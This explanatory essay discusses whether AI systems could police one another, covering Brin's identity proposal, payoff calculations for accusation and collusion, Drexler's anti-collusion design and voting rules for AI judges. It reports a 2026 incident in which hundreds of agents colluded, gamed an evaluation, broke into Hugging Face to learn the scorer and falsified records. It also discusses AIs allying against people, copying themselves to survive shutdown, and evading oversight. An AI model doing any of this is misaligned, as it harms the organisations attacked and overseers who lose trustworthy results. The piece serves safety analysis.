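An accuser must be able to identify which system misbehaved. Brin wants every powerful AI system to have a registered name and a permanent core, which he calls a soul kernel, in the memory of one particular computer. The system could do most of its work elsewhere. Customers and rivals would contact the core to check whom they were dealing with, and would refuse to do business with a system that failed the check. Brin prefers hardware to identity codes because future systems may learn to forge the codes. Less capable systems would need a registered one to vouch for them.

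A system that exposed misconduct would earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Such rewards could also encourage false accusations. Suppose that a successful accusation earns 15 and that judges wrongly uphold 10 per cent of false ones. A false accusation is then worth 1.5 on average. Charging the accuser 2 for every rejected accusation reduces this to

0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.3,

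so lying no longer pays. But an honest system whose evidence is weak enough to convince the judges only 10 per cent of the time would also keep quiet.

Brin also wants the systems to be roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger one could ignore its accusers. Rewarding successful informers with computing power conflicts with this, because it makes them grow. He proposes letting systems that grow and behave well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, though he calls this part tricky. The offspring would start with the same goals and history, which might make them reluctant to report one another. In his 2026 essay, Brin expects AI systems to divide themselves into units easily but have more trouble keeping those units truly separate.

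### Whether rivals would report one another

Systems that are supposed to police one another might cooperate instead, as pricing algorithms may have learned to do. Suppose five AI systems can each gain 20 from a forbidden scheme if none of them reports it. A system that reports gets 15, and one that stays silent gets nothing if another reports. Staying silent is worthwhile only if there is at least a 75 per cent chance that all four others will too. If they decide independently, each must be about 93 per cent likely to stay silent. With 20 systems, that likelihood must be 98.5 per cent.

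Larger groups therefore need more trust, but everyone staying silent is still a Nash equilibrium at any group size, and so is everyone reporting. A reward above 20 would eliminate the silent equilibrium, although the people setting the reward may not know how much a secret scheme is worth to its members.

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can make collusion very hard to sustain, restating an argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He says collusion is easier when the participants are few, have similar histories and goals, can communicate freely, interact repeatedly, and can see what the others did. It is also easier when the scheme can survive a few defectors.

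Designers can reverse each of these conditions. They can use many different systems, have some look for faults in the others' work, and restrict the messages between them. They can also give a system each question separately, with no memory of earlier ones, so that it cannot develop an agreement with the others over time. Drexler points out that competing proposals and independent critics also improve the quality of answers, so developers have reasons to work this way besides preventing collusion.

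His argument mainly concerns systems that answer questions, and he sees no need to build powerful AI as individuals with lasting goals. Brin does want such individuals, and some features of his plan would help them collude. Permanent identities would let systems remember who had informed on whom and retaliate later. A limited number of roughly equal systems could also reach a deal more easily than a large and varied group.

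Critics of Drexler's approach doubt that any arrangement would hold against systems much more intelligent than its designers. If 20 such systems would all do better by cooperating, they might find a way that no human had foreseen, perhaps even predicting one another's choices without exchanging messages. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* gives one reason to expect this, which is that poor reasoners err in different ways but think more alike as they improve. The paper presents this idea as plausible but not essential to the case for such alliances. People might be left out because they could not predict the systems well enough to be reliable partners.

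This worry applies more to two systems debating each other than to hundreds of specialized ones. It also assumes that the systems have more to gain from one another than from people. If two systems each want all of a resource, their alliance may last only until one can overpower the other. If the weaker one foresees this, it might do better by siding with people. Neither side of this dispute has a proof, and both are mostly reasoning about systems that do not exist yet.

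### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents cooperated in serious misconduct although their developer had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

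The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent became an important organizer and, while active, sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this organizer. The agents also developed conventions for owning tasks, vetoing actions and calling a halt.

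Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, but they still tried to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out the answers the test required, but they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

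OpenAI initially said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents met several of Drexler's conditions for collusion. They shared an aim, could see one another's messages and worked together for days. Most of them also ran on the same model. Greenblatt (2026), in a separate summary of the investigation, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and identifies an unreleased internal model as the main one involved. The attack is good evidence that similar agents can cooperate on a large scale, but it provides little evidence about how a deliberately varied group would behave.

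It does show that two of Drexler's safeguards can fail. Limits on communication did not hold, and large numbers of agents did not prevent cooperation, because the scheme didn't need every agent's help. At least one agent refused to take part and described what another agent was doing as malicious, according to a version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, but the attack still went ahead.

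This was not a trial of Brin's proposal. The agents were trying to pass a test of their own skills, so their behaviour does not show what they would have done if reporting had been rewarded more than cheating. The investigation was also limited, because Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they covered mainly the week from 7 to 13 July.

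### Deterring a system with nothing to lose

Even if rivals reported misconduct, the threat of punishment would deter an offender only if the punishment mattered to it. One objection from political science is that AI systems have nothing that others can hold hostage. Unlike a nuclear state, an AI system has no population or territory, and no public that might turn against it after a defeat. People can threaten to switch it off, but this deters only a system that foresees the threat and cares about its own survival. Even then, losing one copy may matter little to it if others survive.

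On this view, controlling AI is more like a government controlling its own army than like deterrence between enemies. Rulers who fear a coup divide the command and restrict what each unit knows, which makes the army less effective. Isolating AI agents and limiting their powers similarly makes them less effective. The government also has to keep supervising the army indefinitely, because no reform makes an army loyal forever.

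However, an agent that does not fear death still has something to lose if it pursues a goal that others can make harder to reach. Brin's outlaw would lose its computing power and trading partners, which would set back almost any long-term project.

Copying itself may help an agent survive without protecting its goal. Suppose a defender has an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each copy. The chance that at least one copy survives is 65 per cent with ten copies and 99.5 per cent with fifty. But if the goal of all fifty is to pass a test, the organizers can cancel every copy's score at once.

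The Hugging Face agents did respond to a threat of this kind. They avoided simply submitting the answers they had worked out, because they expected to be disqualified. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its answer, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Like the attacker in the first section, they acted on their own estimate of the chance of punishment, even though the check behind the threat apparently did not exist.

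Yet the agents responded to the threat by working to disguise their cheating, and the attack grew out of that work. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents falsified small parts of the record. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Still, mutual reporting depends on records that the accused cannot alter.

The payoffs help explain why the agents kept cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1. An agent with an impossible task gets 0 whether it works honestly or is disqualified for cheating, so cheating is worthwhile unless the agent is certain to be caught. If disqualification scored -1 instead of 0, a 50 per cent chance of being caught would be enough to deter the agent. If the test also gave half a point for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, a 25 per cent chance would be enough.

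Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to obtain information for the others. This supports the objection that threatening an individual agent's survival may have no effect. But some of the agents that took risks for the group considered themselves poisoned and already expected to fail, so they may have had little to lose. Their sacrifice also served the aim of fooling the scorer, and someone could have threatened that aim.

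A defender must know an agent's goal to threaten it. The investigators at Hugging Face had the agents' written reasoning, but their conclusion about the motive still differed from OpenAI's first conclusion. A rival in a crisis might have no such records. A defender also can't threaten some goals once the agent has achieved them, such as publishing a secret, because nobody can reverse the result. Anyone who can threaten an agent's goals can also use the threat for extortion.

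Brin would give AI systems more to lose by offering them a place in society. He argues that nobody could give a vote to a program that can make unlimited copies of itself, so a system that wanted citizenship would have to accept a separate identity. Like Salib and Goldstein's proposal for property rights, this would restrain only systems that wanted what society offered.

### Deciding together whom to punish

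Brin does not say how the systems would judge an accusation, and declines to design a court for such powerful beings. The method would affect who gets punished. In the Hugging Face attack, punishing every agent that used the message board would have included about 500 that did not join the attack, though many agents on the board were cheating in other ways. Agents can also be hard to identify. Wijk and colleagues at first mistook part of one agent's name for a phase of a project.

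*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies how a group should decide when to retaliate. The paper concerns states that jointly own their weapons, but the calculation applies to any group of judges. Each member votes on whether to retaliate, and the group retaliates if enough members vote for it.

Suppose four AI systems judge each accusation. Each votes to punish a guilty system 60 per cent of the time and an innocent one 20 per cent of the time, as in the paper's example of low accuracy. If punishment requires two votes, a guilty system escapes when no judge votes to punish it (0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent) or when only one does (4 × 0.6 × 0.4³, or 15.4 per cent). The group therefore punishes a guilty system 82 per cent of the time.

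| Votes needed | Chance of punishing the guilty | Chance of punishing the innocent | Largest gain that the rule deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 59% | 19 |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | 32 |
| 3 | 48% | 3% | 22 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.2% | 6 |

For the last column, we assume that a punished system loses 50, that an offender keeps what it gained, and that each system is judged once, whether or not it has misbehaved. When two votes are needed, the expected loss is 0.82 × 50, or 41, for an offender and 9 for an innocent system. Misconduct adds 32 to the expected loss, so a system benefits from it only if it gains more than 32.

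A rule that requires all four votes almost never punishes an innocent system, but it deters very little. A rule that requires only one vote catches nearly every offender, but it punishes innocent systems so often that good behaviour gives them little protection. Aambø's condition for an attack leaves out this loss of protection, so in that model a rule that reacts more easily always deters more, and false alarms appear only as a separate danger.

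Aambø compared several ways of dividing votes under 14 assumptions about the members' accuracy. Equal votes did best overall, and letting one member decide alone did worst, which counts against appointing a single AI judge. With equal votes, the best rule usually required two votes out of four, which Aambø calls a majority although it is only half. Excluding one case in which the members were almost guessing, members using this rule punished real attacks 92 per cent of the time on average and retaliated by mistake 12 per cent of the time.

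Those averages are less reassuring if most accusations are false, for the same reason that spies looking for a rare AI project raise mostly false alarms. If only 5 of every 100 accused systems were guilty, the group might prefer to require three votes, even though more offenders would go free.

The calculation also assumes that the members judge independently, which Aambø concedes is highly unlikely in practice. AI systems with similar training may make the same mistakes. If the four judges always voted alike, they would punish the guilty 60 per cent of the time and the innocent 20 per cent under every rule, so four judges would be no better than one. Collusion does more damage. If two of the four never voted to punish an ally, the judges would catch that ally only 36 per cent of the time under a rule requiring two votes, and never under a rule requiring three.

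A group could require more votes for harsher punishments. Two votes might be enough for a temporary refusal to do business, which the group could reverse if it turned out to be wrong, while permanent shutdown might require three. This would reduce the harm from false accusations, but a guilty system could use the time between the two decisions to copy itself elsewhere or attack its judges.
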